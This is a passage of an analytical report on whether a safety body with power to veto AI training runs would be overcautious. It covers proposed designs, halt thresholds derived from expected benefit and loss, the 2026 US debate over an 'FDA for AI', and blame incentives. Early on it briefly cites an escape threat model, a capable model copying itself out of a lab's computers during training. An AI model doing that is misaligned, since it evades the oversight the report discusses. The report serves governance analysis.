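# Overcaution in a safety body that can veto AI training

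## What a safety body with a veto over AI training would decide

A safety body is a unit inside an AI laboratory that can stop a training run on safety grounds. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further, and it often lasts weeks or months. Most proposals for such bodies appear in plans for large public AI projects. Some of these projects would be joint laboratories, which are AI developers that several states own and govern together. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) treats a joint laboratory as one possible answer to the risks of highly advanced AI, and looks for precedents in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

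The body decides whether a training run may start or continue. It can issue a clearance, which allows the run, or a halt, which blocks it temporarily or permanently. It rules long before the public can use the model because some dangers arise earlier. A thief could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while only the laboratory's staff are using it, or a capable enough model could copy itself out of the laboratory's computers before training ends.

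No joint laboratory with a safety body that can veto AI training exists as of December 2026, so any account of what the body would decide has to rely on proposals.

### Three designs

The philosopher William MacAskill sketched a multinational project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that he describes as work-in-progress. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental satellite organisation. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow ownership, with 52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight founders together. Most decisions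 would need a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. Certain major decisions, including deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The note doesn't list starting or stopping a training run among these, so the United States could apparently do either by itself, within a scaling policy that the members would adopt by supermajority.

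MacAskill argues that a project with a monopoly on AGI would have room to slow down, and that pausing for even a few months at a time could be very valuable. He would accept faster development overall in exchange for the ability to stop and start. But he gives that ability to the project as a whole and proposes no separate safety body. The closest thing to a veto in his design is a kill switch in the project's data centres, which the leaders of every founding member would have access to. It is meant to guard against the United States taking over the data centres.

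A board that really could refuse a run appears in Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Her laboratory is a national one, a single project under the control of the US government. The board would be civilian-led and consist of technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. She lists four checkpoints:

1. Before pre-training, the long first phase of training, once the plans for the run are final.
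2. After pre-training and before post-training, in which developers tune the model for particular tasks and add safety features.
3. Before internal deployment, when the laboratory's own staff begin to use the model, for instance to speed up research. The board could approve some uses and refuse others.
4. Before any expansion of permissions, such as access to further systems, data or computing power.

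At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board voted for it, so a minority could block it. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the board or the supermajority, but on a board of five (the number of commissioners at the US nuclear regulator, one of her models), a two-thirds rule would let two members stop a run. Staff could also stop a run in an emergency, though longer pauses would need more senior sign-off.

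She wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategic questions to others as far as possible, so it would have no duty to weigh the downsides of a halt. She also accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that watertight ones may not be possible before such models can be trained. She still wants the project to hold strictly to the standard, so she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

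The third design is for a European AI laboratory, named after the particle physics laboratory CERN. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. A Member Representative Board, with one political representative per country, would hold ultimate control and take major decisions by a supermajority weighted partly by each country's investment. Two boards of independent experts would report to it. One, the Scaling and Deployment Board, would help write the laboratory's safety framework, audit how staff apply it, and recommend whether to scale up a programme. The Member Representative Board would approve or reject the significant scaling decisions that the experts propose.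 This gives the experts some influence over the agenda, but Petropoulos and colleagues describe their recommendations as advisory.

Only Hastings-Woodhouse's project gives a safety body a real veto, and it is national, while MacAskill's project and the European one are international. A safety body that can stop training inside a joint laboratory would combine Hastings-Woodhouse's board with the ownership in the other two designs, and none of the three proposes exactly that.

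The US government has not taken on the role either. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, states that the United States has no licensing of frontier AI and no legal authority to halt it. Six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that provides for internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

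### Four outcomes and two mistakes

The body either halts a training run or clears it. A run is dangerous if letting it go ahead would cause a serious accident, and safe otherwise, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Ruling | The run is dangerous | The run is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Accident avoided | Benefit forgone |
| Clearance | Accident happens | Benefit arrives |

A forgone benefit is any good that is lost or delayed because the body halted a training run, such as a medicine that arrives two years late or never.

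When the body rules, nobody knows which column applies. The members have test results and a rough idea of the odds, and it would be unfair to judge them by anything else. A mistaken halt is therefore one that stops a run that should have gone ahead given the evidence at the time, and a mistaken clearance allows a run that the same standard says should have been stopped. If the body clears a run despite strong signs of danger in the tests and nothing happens, the clearance was still mistaken, though probably no one will ever complain about it. If it clears a run on good evidence and an accident follows, it may simply have had bad luck.

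People usually find out whether a training run was dangerous if it goes ahead, but often don't if the body halts it. Preventing an accident and giving up a benefit look much the same to them.

"Mistaken halt" and "mistaken clearance" are clearer names for the two mistakes than Type I and Type II error, because writers in this field use those statistical labels in opposite senses. Henry Miller, a Hoover Institution fellow who writes about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls approving a harmful product a Type I error and failing to approve a good one a Type II error, according to NCPA's summary of his view in *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), a working paper on AI governance, uses Type I for wrongly blocking an innovation.

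Both uses of "Type I error" are defensible. In statistics, the term means rejecting a starting assumption that is true. Wrongly approving a product is therefore a Type I error if the starting assumption is that the product is harmful, and wrongly blocking it is one if the assumption is that it is harmless.

### Approval first, or proceed unless stopped

A laboratory also has to choose a starting assumption, which it does by setting a default rule. An approval-first rule requires the safety body to clear a run before it can start or continue, while the opposite rule lets a run proceed unless the body stops it.

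The rules can require the body's approval before a training run starts, or they can let the run go ahead unless the body objects. The choice between these defaults makes little difference when the evidence is clear and the body rules in good time. It matters when the evidence is thin, the members cannot agree, or the body is slow, because the default then stops or permits the run without anyone having decided to. The default also determines whether the team has to justify the run or the body has to justify stopping it.

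Hastings-Woodhouse uses both rules. Her checkpoints are approval-first. Between checkpoints, a run proceeds unless someone stops it, but after an emergency pause the team needs a safety case before it may resume. Under MacAskill's approval-first rule, members of his project could train their own models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic a run uses) only with the project's approval. He sets no such condition for the project's own runs.

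The choice between the two defaults is an old dispute in technology policy, usually framed as a debate over the precautionary principle. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) criticizes the principle, arguing that under almost every version of it, regulators treat an innovation as guilty until proven innocent, which results in "permissioned innovation". *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) defends placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky action, but only in extreme cases, where the harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. Taleb considers the principle out of place for anything less.

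Applied to AI, this narrower version turns the disagreement into a question of fact. Someone who thinks a training run could end in a permanent loss of human control will put it in Taleb's extreme class and want it approved before it starts, while someone who expects accidents to be local and repairable will not. A laboratory could also require approval before its largest runs and let the many small experiments around them proceed unless the board vetoes them. Hastings-Woodhouse leans this way when she asks the board to concentrate on the project's largest, frontier-pushing model.

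### The overcaution argument

Critics of a safety body with a veto argue that it would stop too much. When a model causes an accident after being cleared, there are known victims and an official who signed the approval, whereas the people a halted model would have helped do not know who they are and so cannot complain. Miller describes this effect at the FDA, where approving a harmful product brings attacks from the media and patient groups and investigations by Congress, while failing to approve a good one usually draws little attention, which makes the second error more likely. Officials in a safety body would face the same incentives. If they expect blame for accidents and none for lost benefits, they will be overcautious, setting their halt threshold (the probability of an accident above which they stop a run) lower than the one that gives the best expected result for the public. The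 argument does not assume bad faith, but it does assume that blame falls as unequally as Miller says and that officials respond to it.

### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

American politicians and AI executives argued over a closely related question through much of 2026. In the spring Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared a planned White House framework for AI to the FDA. The comparison fitted badly, as Görgen (2026) points out in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, because the draft order was voluntary and one clause ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Even so, Trump postponed the order on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it, and said that it "could have been a blocker".

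Three weeks later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for much more. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, and used the Federal Aviation Administration as its example. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only over those risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) called these ideas far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted fresh accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

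In the same essay, Amodei makes much of the case against overcautious regulators. He expects AI to produce many more new drugs, and in medicine he worries more about agencies slowing progress than about their missing important risks. He asks the FDA to avoid "excessive skepticism". His position is consistent if AI models are more dangerous than the drugs they help to discover, but it shows that a supporter of blocking powers can accept that a regulator may be too cautious.

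David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, rejected this approach at a G20 meeting on 1 September. According to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026), he said that an approval agency would be a disaster for the United States. He argued that new drugs and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. He predicted a "DMV for AI", after the motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He preferred "permissionless innovation" under existing law, and was open to audits and disclosure rules. His complaint is mostly about delay rather than overcaution. Delay can do the public great harm even if every decision is correct, and an agency that decides quickly could still refuse too much.

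Sacks did not end the debate. Two weeks later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted exactly that kind of power in a draft bill. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said that companies should have to convince a federal regulator before they release a model, as drug makers do. He called this "the very least we should have for AI" (Entrepreneur, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

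Most of these people were arguing about release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that laboratories should continue to develop models freely, as drug companies do with experimental compounds, and that the checks should come before a model reaches the market. A safety body with a veto over training would apply the check during development. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much danger a model poses before release, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it poses a great deal.

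After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, proposals of both default types were in circulation:

- The Ban Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence whose permission laboratories would need to work on advanced AI, as Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, explains. This is an approval-first rule, and it reaches training itself.
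- Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, not yet an introduced bill, would require federal approval of high-risk systems before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let systems run unless the Department of Homeland Security ordered a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. A model still in training would therefore seem to escape it.

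The Associated Press reported that by early December lawmakers had no clear consensus on which of these ideas to include in a final bill, and Trump still favoured self-policing by the industry.

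## When halting a training run is the right decision

A critic who accuses a safety body of overcaution needs some idea of the best threshold for halting a training run. This threshold depends on how much good the run would do and how much harm an accident would do.

### The halt threshold

Call the benefit of a run that goes well *B* and the loss from an accident *L*, and measure both against what happens if the run never takes place. Let *p* be the probability of an accident, given the evidence at the time. If the body clears the run, the expected result is

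(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

If it halts the run for good, the result is zero. Halting is better when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is larger than the expected benefit, (1 − *p*) × *B*. Rearranged, this says that the body should halt the run when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose an accident would do a hundred times as much harm as a successful run does good. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 100, the threshold is an accident probability of 1/101, or about 1%. Clearing a run with a 3% chance of an accident has an expected result of about −2, so the body should halt it. At 0.3%, the expected result is about +0.7, so the body should let the run go ahead.

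Real runs can partly succeed or go slightly wrong, so *B* and *L* have to stand for averages. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as being as bad as a certain loss of 1. A public that dreads very large losses would in effect use a larger *L*, which lowers the threshold.

With a threshold this low, most correct halts will stop runs that would have done no harm. Of every 100 runs the body halts right at the threshold, about 99 would have been harmless, and even at an accident probability of 5%, about 95 would have been. Showing that nearly all the halted runs would have been harmless therefore does not show that the body was overcautious, because a body with the right threshold would have much the same record.

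Better evidence of overcaution would be an accident rate far below 1% among the runs that the body only just decided to halt. This evidence is very hard to collect because the laboratory doesn't carry out the runs that the body stops. Even if it later carried out 100 of them without an accident, the true risk could still be 1% per run, since 100 runs at that risk have a 37% chance of producing no accidents. It would take about 300 accident-free runs to make a 1% risk look implausible, which is 30 years of runs for a laboratory with ten such runs a year.

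### Temporary halts

A laboratory loses less from a temporary halt than from a permanent one, because it can still collect the benefit of the training run later. A temporary halt is the right decision when the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, is greater than the loss from the delay.

Suppose that a 60-day halt loses 0.05, or 5% of the run's benefit, and that *L* is still 100. If the laboratory can use the 60 days to cut the risk from 1% to 0.8%, the halt is worth about 0.2, four times the loss. If the risk starts at 0.2% and falls to 0.18%, the halt is worth only about 0.02, and the run should go ahead. To be worthwhile, the halt must cut the risk by more than 0.05 percentage points.

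The 1% threshold therefore applies only to permanent halts. A body can be right to pause a run with a risk of 0.5% if the pause lowers the risk to 0.4%, a benefit of 0.1 percentage points. A 60-day delay does as much harm as 0.05 percentage points of risk, so the pause is a net loss if it produces neither better safeguards nor new test results. Each extension needs its own justification. If the first 60 days would remove 0.2 percentage points of risk and the next 60 only 0.04, the body should let the run resume after the first 60.

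### What it costs to delay AI

Research on the value of AI mostly concerns the technology as a whole, so it can give only a rough idea of what a single run is worth. The results also vary enormously, mainly because researchers count different people and different benefits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) took an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises the earlier paper as showing that even very long delays in technology can in theory be optimal if they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster. If humanity could flourish for a million years, a one-year delay would lose about a millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than one in a million.

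In the 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because new medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. In his simplest model, the world launches superintelligence now or never, and a failed launch kills everyone immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if the risk of failure is below 97%. That figure is the halt threshold when *B* is the 1,360 years gained and *L* is the 40 years lost. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

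He then allows for a delay during which safety research lowers the risk. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress. The figures below come from the version that does not discount future years.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
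| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if the risk hardly falls, and a short wait is enough if it falls very fast. Discounting future years by 3% a year makes waiting more attractive in this model, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, discounting raises the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years.

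A simple count of lives provides a check on Bostrom's figures. About 170,000 people die every day. If a halt delayed superintelligence by 60 days, and superintelligence would have prevented nearly all deaths, about 10 million people would die in that time. In a world of 8 billion people, cutting the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.8% saves 16 million lives in expectation, and cutting it from 0.2% to 0.18% saves 1.6 million. By this count, only the larger cut justifies a 60-day halt. Neither halt is justified under Bostrom's models, which use a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. That rate fits the average remaining lifespan but is about three times today's rate, and it implies about 33 million deaths in 60 days. His models therefore probably overstate the harm of short pauses.

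In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the AI exists, because researchers can study the real system, so the best time to pause is between development and wide release. With a starting risk of 20%, the pause lasts between 3.6 months and 1.3 years in seven of his eight scenarios, and the eighth has no pause. For a safety body, this would favour halts at the later checkpoints over halts before training begins. But in the models, all the danger comes at launch, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse expects some of it earlier, through theft or escape. Including those earlier dangers would strengthen the case for early halts.

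Bostrom says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Economists have studied a similar question about growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of human extinction. Society should stop using it when the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. At 10% growth, society should therefore stop today if the yearly risk is about 1.7% or higher.

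In Jones's model, if the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, society should continue until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, it takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, it should stop immediately in both cases. Jones calls these two risk levels "completely made up", so the results are most useful for showing how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

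He makes an exception for medicine. An AI that greatly reduced mortality could justify much larger risks, because longer lives are the same kind of good as the lives at risk, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. This also explains why Bostrom's thresholds are so high.

Jones's model has no option to pause and make the AI safer, but Houlden (2024) adds one in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post that extends the model. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses, and the corrected version finds that pausing is optimal for some input values. A separate exercise, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If that is right, a laboratory's leaders could sincerely want to go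 ahead with a run that would leave the public, including future generations, worse off.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers a technology that could be misused, where society learns about the danger as the technology spreads through different sectors of the economy. The best path is gradual adoption, which typically starts slowly and speeds up. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption, because a more productive technology can also do more damage and so there is more to gain from learning about the danger first. A safety body therefore should not automatically set a higher threshold for a very promising run, since the threshold stays the same if *B* and *L* both double.

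In this model, firms adopt the technology too fast when they don't bear all of the damage they cause. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that applying the same rule to every sector would help but generally wouldn't be enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the economists suggest that a tax on machine learning, combined with limits on its use in particular sectors, might work best. All of this concerns the use of AI rather than its training. In the model, society learns from experience, which a halt before training does not provide.

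### Idle computers and rivals

A halt can also leave expensive chips idle. Suppose a laboratory paid $10 billion for the chips behind a run and expects them to last five years. The chips lose about $330 million in value over 60 days, whether or not anyone uses them. If a successful run is worth $10 billion to the public, the delay cost of 0.05 comes to $500 million, and idle chips could account for two-thirds of it. The laboratory can reduce this loss by using the chips for other projects or for the safety tests that the halt is waiting for. Even if the chips stay idle, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $2 billion on the same scale, so this halt would still be right.

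A halt can expose the public to a more dangerous run if it leads a less careful developer to take over the work. Suppose the laboratory's run has a 2% chance of an accident, and clearing it has an expected result of about −1, so the body would normally stop it. A rival's version has a 5% chance of an accident and an expected result of about −4. Clearing the laboratory's run is the less harmful choice if the chance that a halt brings about the rival's run is more than about one in four.

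This argument is easy to abuse because every developer in a race can make it about the others. It also applies only to rival runs that the halt would cause. If the rival was going ahead anyway, halting still removes the laboratory's own 2% risk. The case for a halt may also get stronger, since the public would get some of the benefits from the rival's model. A joint laboratory that included most of the leading AI countries would have fewer rivals, which is part of MacAskill's case for a project with a monopoly.

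Bostrom lists further ways in which a pause could backfire:

- Work could move underground, to less cooperative states, or into the military.
- Chips and algorithms could continue to improve during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ends.
- A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one.

Several of these would happen only if the whole industry paused, so a 60-day halt of one run is unlikely to cause them. But the body should account for them where they apply. If a halt makes the next run more dangerous, it reduces risk by less than the current run's test results suggest.

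### When nobody knows the probability

The calculations so far assume that the body knows the probability of an accident. In practice its members may have only a few imperfect tests and a wide range of expert opinion.

If the body must choose once between clearing a run and halting it permanently, it can use the average of the risk estimates. If half of the experts it trusts put the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 3%, the average is about 1.55%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the body should halt the run. But if 60 days of testing would show which group is right, the body should pause the run and test it. There is an even chance that testing would show a risk of only 0.1%, and the body could then clear the run. Allowing for the delay, the expected result of testing is about +0.4, compared with zero for a permanent halt and about −0.6 for immediate clearance.

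Bostrom finds something similar when he adds safety tests to his models. The best plan is then a policy that responds to the test results, rather than a fixed delay. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increase the risk. Good tests can therefore reduce overcaution as well as justify halts.

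Kaivanto offers a more general method, which he uses to reconcile weak forms of the precautionary principle and its rival, the innovation principle. The weak precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The weak innovation principle requires regulators to count the benefits lost by blocking an innovation. Kaivanto argues that the two are compatible because both require the regulator to count the harm from wrongly allowing an innovation and from wrongly blocking one.

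Some stronger versions of the precautionary principle require proof that no damage will occur, which amounts to making *L* infinite. The halt threshold then falls to zero, and no run could go ahead because every run carries some risk. Extreme versions of the innovation principle make the opposite error by treating lost innovation as infinitely bad.

His method comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with decisions based on noisy evidence. Dangerous innovations tend to get higher scores on a test than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The regulator needs a cut-off score above which it will step in. At the best cut-off, the result is more likely to come from a dangerous innovation than from a harmless one by a factor of

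(harmless share / dangerous share) × (cost of stopping a harmless one / cost of clearing a dangerous one)

If one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and *B* and *L* are still 1 and 100, the factor is 999 × 1/100, or about 10. The body should halt a run if a dangerous run is more than ten times as likely as a safe one to produce its test result. A result that is ten times as likely raises the probability of an accident from 0.1% to about 1%, the halt threshold from before.

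The same expression determines whether the regulator should wait for a test. If it is very small, the expected harm from clearing a dangerous innovation far exceeds the expected loss from stopping a safe one, and the regulator should stop the innovation whatever the test is likely to show. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If it is very large, the innovation gets a green light. Values in between give an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring. The amber range shrinks as tests become less informative and disappears when they are useless. The regulator should then stop the innovation if the expression is below 1 and allow it if it is above 1, so a lack of information does not by itself favour either decision. For example, a training run from a group in which one in 1,000 is dangerous would go ahead, since the expression is about 10, but one from a group in which one in 20 is dangerous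 would be stopped, since it is about 0.2.

However, the prospect of learning more can favour caution. Kaivanto draws on work by Gollier and colleagues (2000), who found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early measures when damage is irreversible and society expects to learn more. A safety body can therefore have reason to halt a training run that might cause irreversible damage, since it can still approve the run later.

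He also criticizes the usual scientific standard of proof. In many fields, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do. Economists have raised a similar objection to the standard in drug trials. If an accident would do a hundred times as much harm as the run would do good, a test that finds no statistically significant sign of danger may be a poor reason to clear the run.

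The method is hardest to use on the models that a joint laboratory would train. Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. This limits the damage and lets everyone learn how bad each of the two mistakes would be. But he thinks sandboxes are a poor fit for general-purpose AI models, because their uses are open-ended and nobody can list all the benefits and harms. A safety body could still use the method to organise its reasoning, but it should not expect exact values of *B* and *L*.

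### Disagreement about the size of the loss

Without exact values, people will disagree about which halts are excessive even when they agree on the probability of an accident. The table shows how much the decision depends on *L* when *B* is 1. The last column gives the value of a halt that cuts the risk from 0.2% to 0.18%. That value has to exceed 0.05 for the halt to be worth a 60-day delay.

| Loss from an accident (*L*) | Halt threshold | Value of the temporary halt |
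|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

People who fear the irreversible ruin Taleb has in mind would choose one of the larger figures near the bottom, or an even larger one, while others might choose one near the top.

People can also differ because they stand to gain different things. Jones points out that extra consumption is worth more to the poor, so they should be more willing than the rich to gamble on rapid growth. Bostrom makes a similar point about old or ill people, who have less time to wait for new medicine. A joint laboratory would have to set one threshold for member states with different incomes and age structures.

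Kaivanto expects opposing interest groups to contest every number in his model. He also warns that the dispute gets worse when people stop trusting the science. If the groups give the tests no weight, each relies on its own view of the costs, and some will want to remove all restrictions while others will want to shut down AI innovation.

In a laboratory, the disagreement could be much calmer and the data still might not resolve it. Suppose a run has a 0.5% probability of an accident and more time would not make it any safer. A critic who sets *L* at 100 would consider halting it overcautious, while a safety body member who sets *L* at 1,000 would consider clearing it reckless, even if both accepted every test result.

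## How unequal blame moves the decision

The thresholds worked out so far are right for the public. But the officials on a safety body also have careers to protect, and the overcaution argument is that this makes them halt too many runs. How many they halt depends on how unequal the blame is and who assigns it.

### Blame weights

A blame weight measures how strongly people hold a loss of a given size against the officials who decided. Let *a* be the weight on accidents and *f* the weight on forgone benefits. Officials who care only about blame will halt a run when the blame they expect from clearing it, *a* × *p* × *L*, is greater than the blame they expect from halting it, *f* × (1 − *p*) × *B*. They therefore halt when

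*p* > *fB* / (*fB* + *aL*)

Only the ratio of the two weights matters. If *a* and *f* are equal, the officials use the right threshold, however harsh the blame is. But if people blame them only a tenth as much for a forgone benefit as for an accident, then with *B* = 1 and *L* = 100 the threshold falls from about 1% to about 0.1%, and the body wrongly halts every run whose accident risk lies between those two figures.

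Some of these mistakes do much more harm than others. A run with a 0.9% chance of an accident has an expected result of only about +0.1, so the public loses little if the body stops it. At 0.2% the expected result is about +0.8, and stopping the run loses most of the benefit. The total harm depends on how many runs fall in the gap. If nearly all of a laboratory's runs are either clearly safe or clearly dangerous, unequal blame will change few decisions.

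The same weights also distort decisions about temporary pauses. A 60-day delay that harms the public by 0.05 counts as only 0.005 to these officials, so they will pause a run to cut its risk by as little as 0.005 percentage points, even though the pause is worthwhile for the public only if it cuts risk by at least 0.05 points. In the earlier example, a second 60-day pause would have removed only 0.04 points of risk, so the run should have resumed, but this body would extend the pause. Overcaution could therefore show up as repeatedly extended pauses, even if the body seldom refuses a run outright.

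The effect of unequal blame is hard to detect from outside. Making *a* ten times as large as *f* moves the threshold exactly as much as making *L* ten times larger. An official who believes *L* is 100 and fears blame in that ratio will make the same decisions as an impartial one who believes *L* is 1,000, so a critic cannot prove overcaution from the threshold alone.

### A ceiling on blame

An official can lose a job, a career and a reputation, but not much more. Blame therefore can't keep growing with the size of an accident. Suppose blame grows until the loss reaches 100 and then stops, and *f* is still a tenth of *a*. The table shows the result when *B* is 1.

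| True loss (*L*) | Right threshold | Body's threshold | The body is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% | Overcautious |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% | Overcautious |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | About right |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | Too lax |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | Far too lax |

In the last row, the right threshold is about one in a million, but the body still halts a run only if the risk is above 0.1%. It would clear a run with a risk of 0.05%, although the expected loss is 500 and the benefit is 1. The body is therefore too lax about catastrophes, even though it is overcautious about moderate accidents.

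The ceiling is this report's own extension of the blame argument, not a published result about safety bodies. It closely resembles a result in the economics of liability. In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to take care.

If the ceiling is real, making blame more equal can backfire, because unequal blame partly makes up for the ceiling. With *a* and *f* equal and the ceiling still at 100, the body's threshold would be about 1% for every loss of 100 or more. That is right for a loss of 100, but ten times worse than before for a loss of 1,000,000. A reform that removes only one of the two distortions may therefore do harm.

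Officials' own concern for the public matters most when the possible loss is very large. Suppose they care about the public result, but give it 1% of the weight they give to blame for an accident. For a loss of 100, the threshold stays near 0.1%. For a loss of 1,000,000, it falls to about 1 in 92,000, which is still 11 times too high. Without that concern, it would be 1,000 times too high. The members' own views about catastrophe could therefore matter more than any system of rewards and penalties.

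### Who notices each mistake

Officials get blamed for a loss only if somebody notices it and has a reason to complain. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, blame others, leave unpopular decisions to someone else, or switch to the popular side.

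Voters would probably see an accident as a loss and a medicine that never arrives as a missed gain, so Weaver's argument supports the critics of a safety body. He was writing about elected politicians, whereas a safety body would consist of appointed experts, but politicians can pass blame down to appointees. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study by the political scientists Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data suggested poor performance.

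Weaver's account predicts that the member governments of a joint laboratory would leave the hard decisions to the safety body and then blame it for bad results. The governments and the public might disagree about which results are bad. Most voters would experience a halted run as a gain they never had, but a government that has paid for the run, or a team that has spent a year preparing it, would experience the halt as a loss.

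### Officials who want to avoid complaints

Economists have modelled what happens when the people an official regulates complain about only one kind of mistake. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007 working paper; final version 2009) considers a regulator who sets prices for an electricity company. The regulator should open a review to lower prices if the company's costs have fallen, and leave the company alone if they have risen. Only the company knows its true costs. The regulator sees an imperfect signal of them, which is more accurate for abler regulators.

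The company always prefers a generous decision, so it threatens to publicise the truth if the regulator is wrongly tough, and keeps quiet about wrongly generous decisions. Future employers and fellow professionals judge the regulator's ability by what becomes public.

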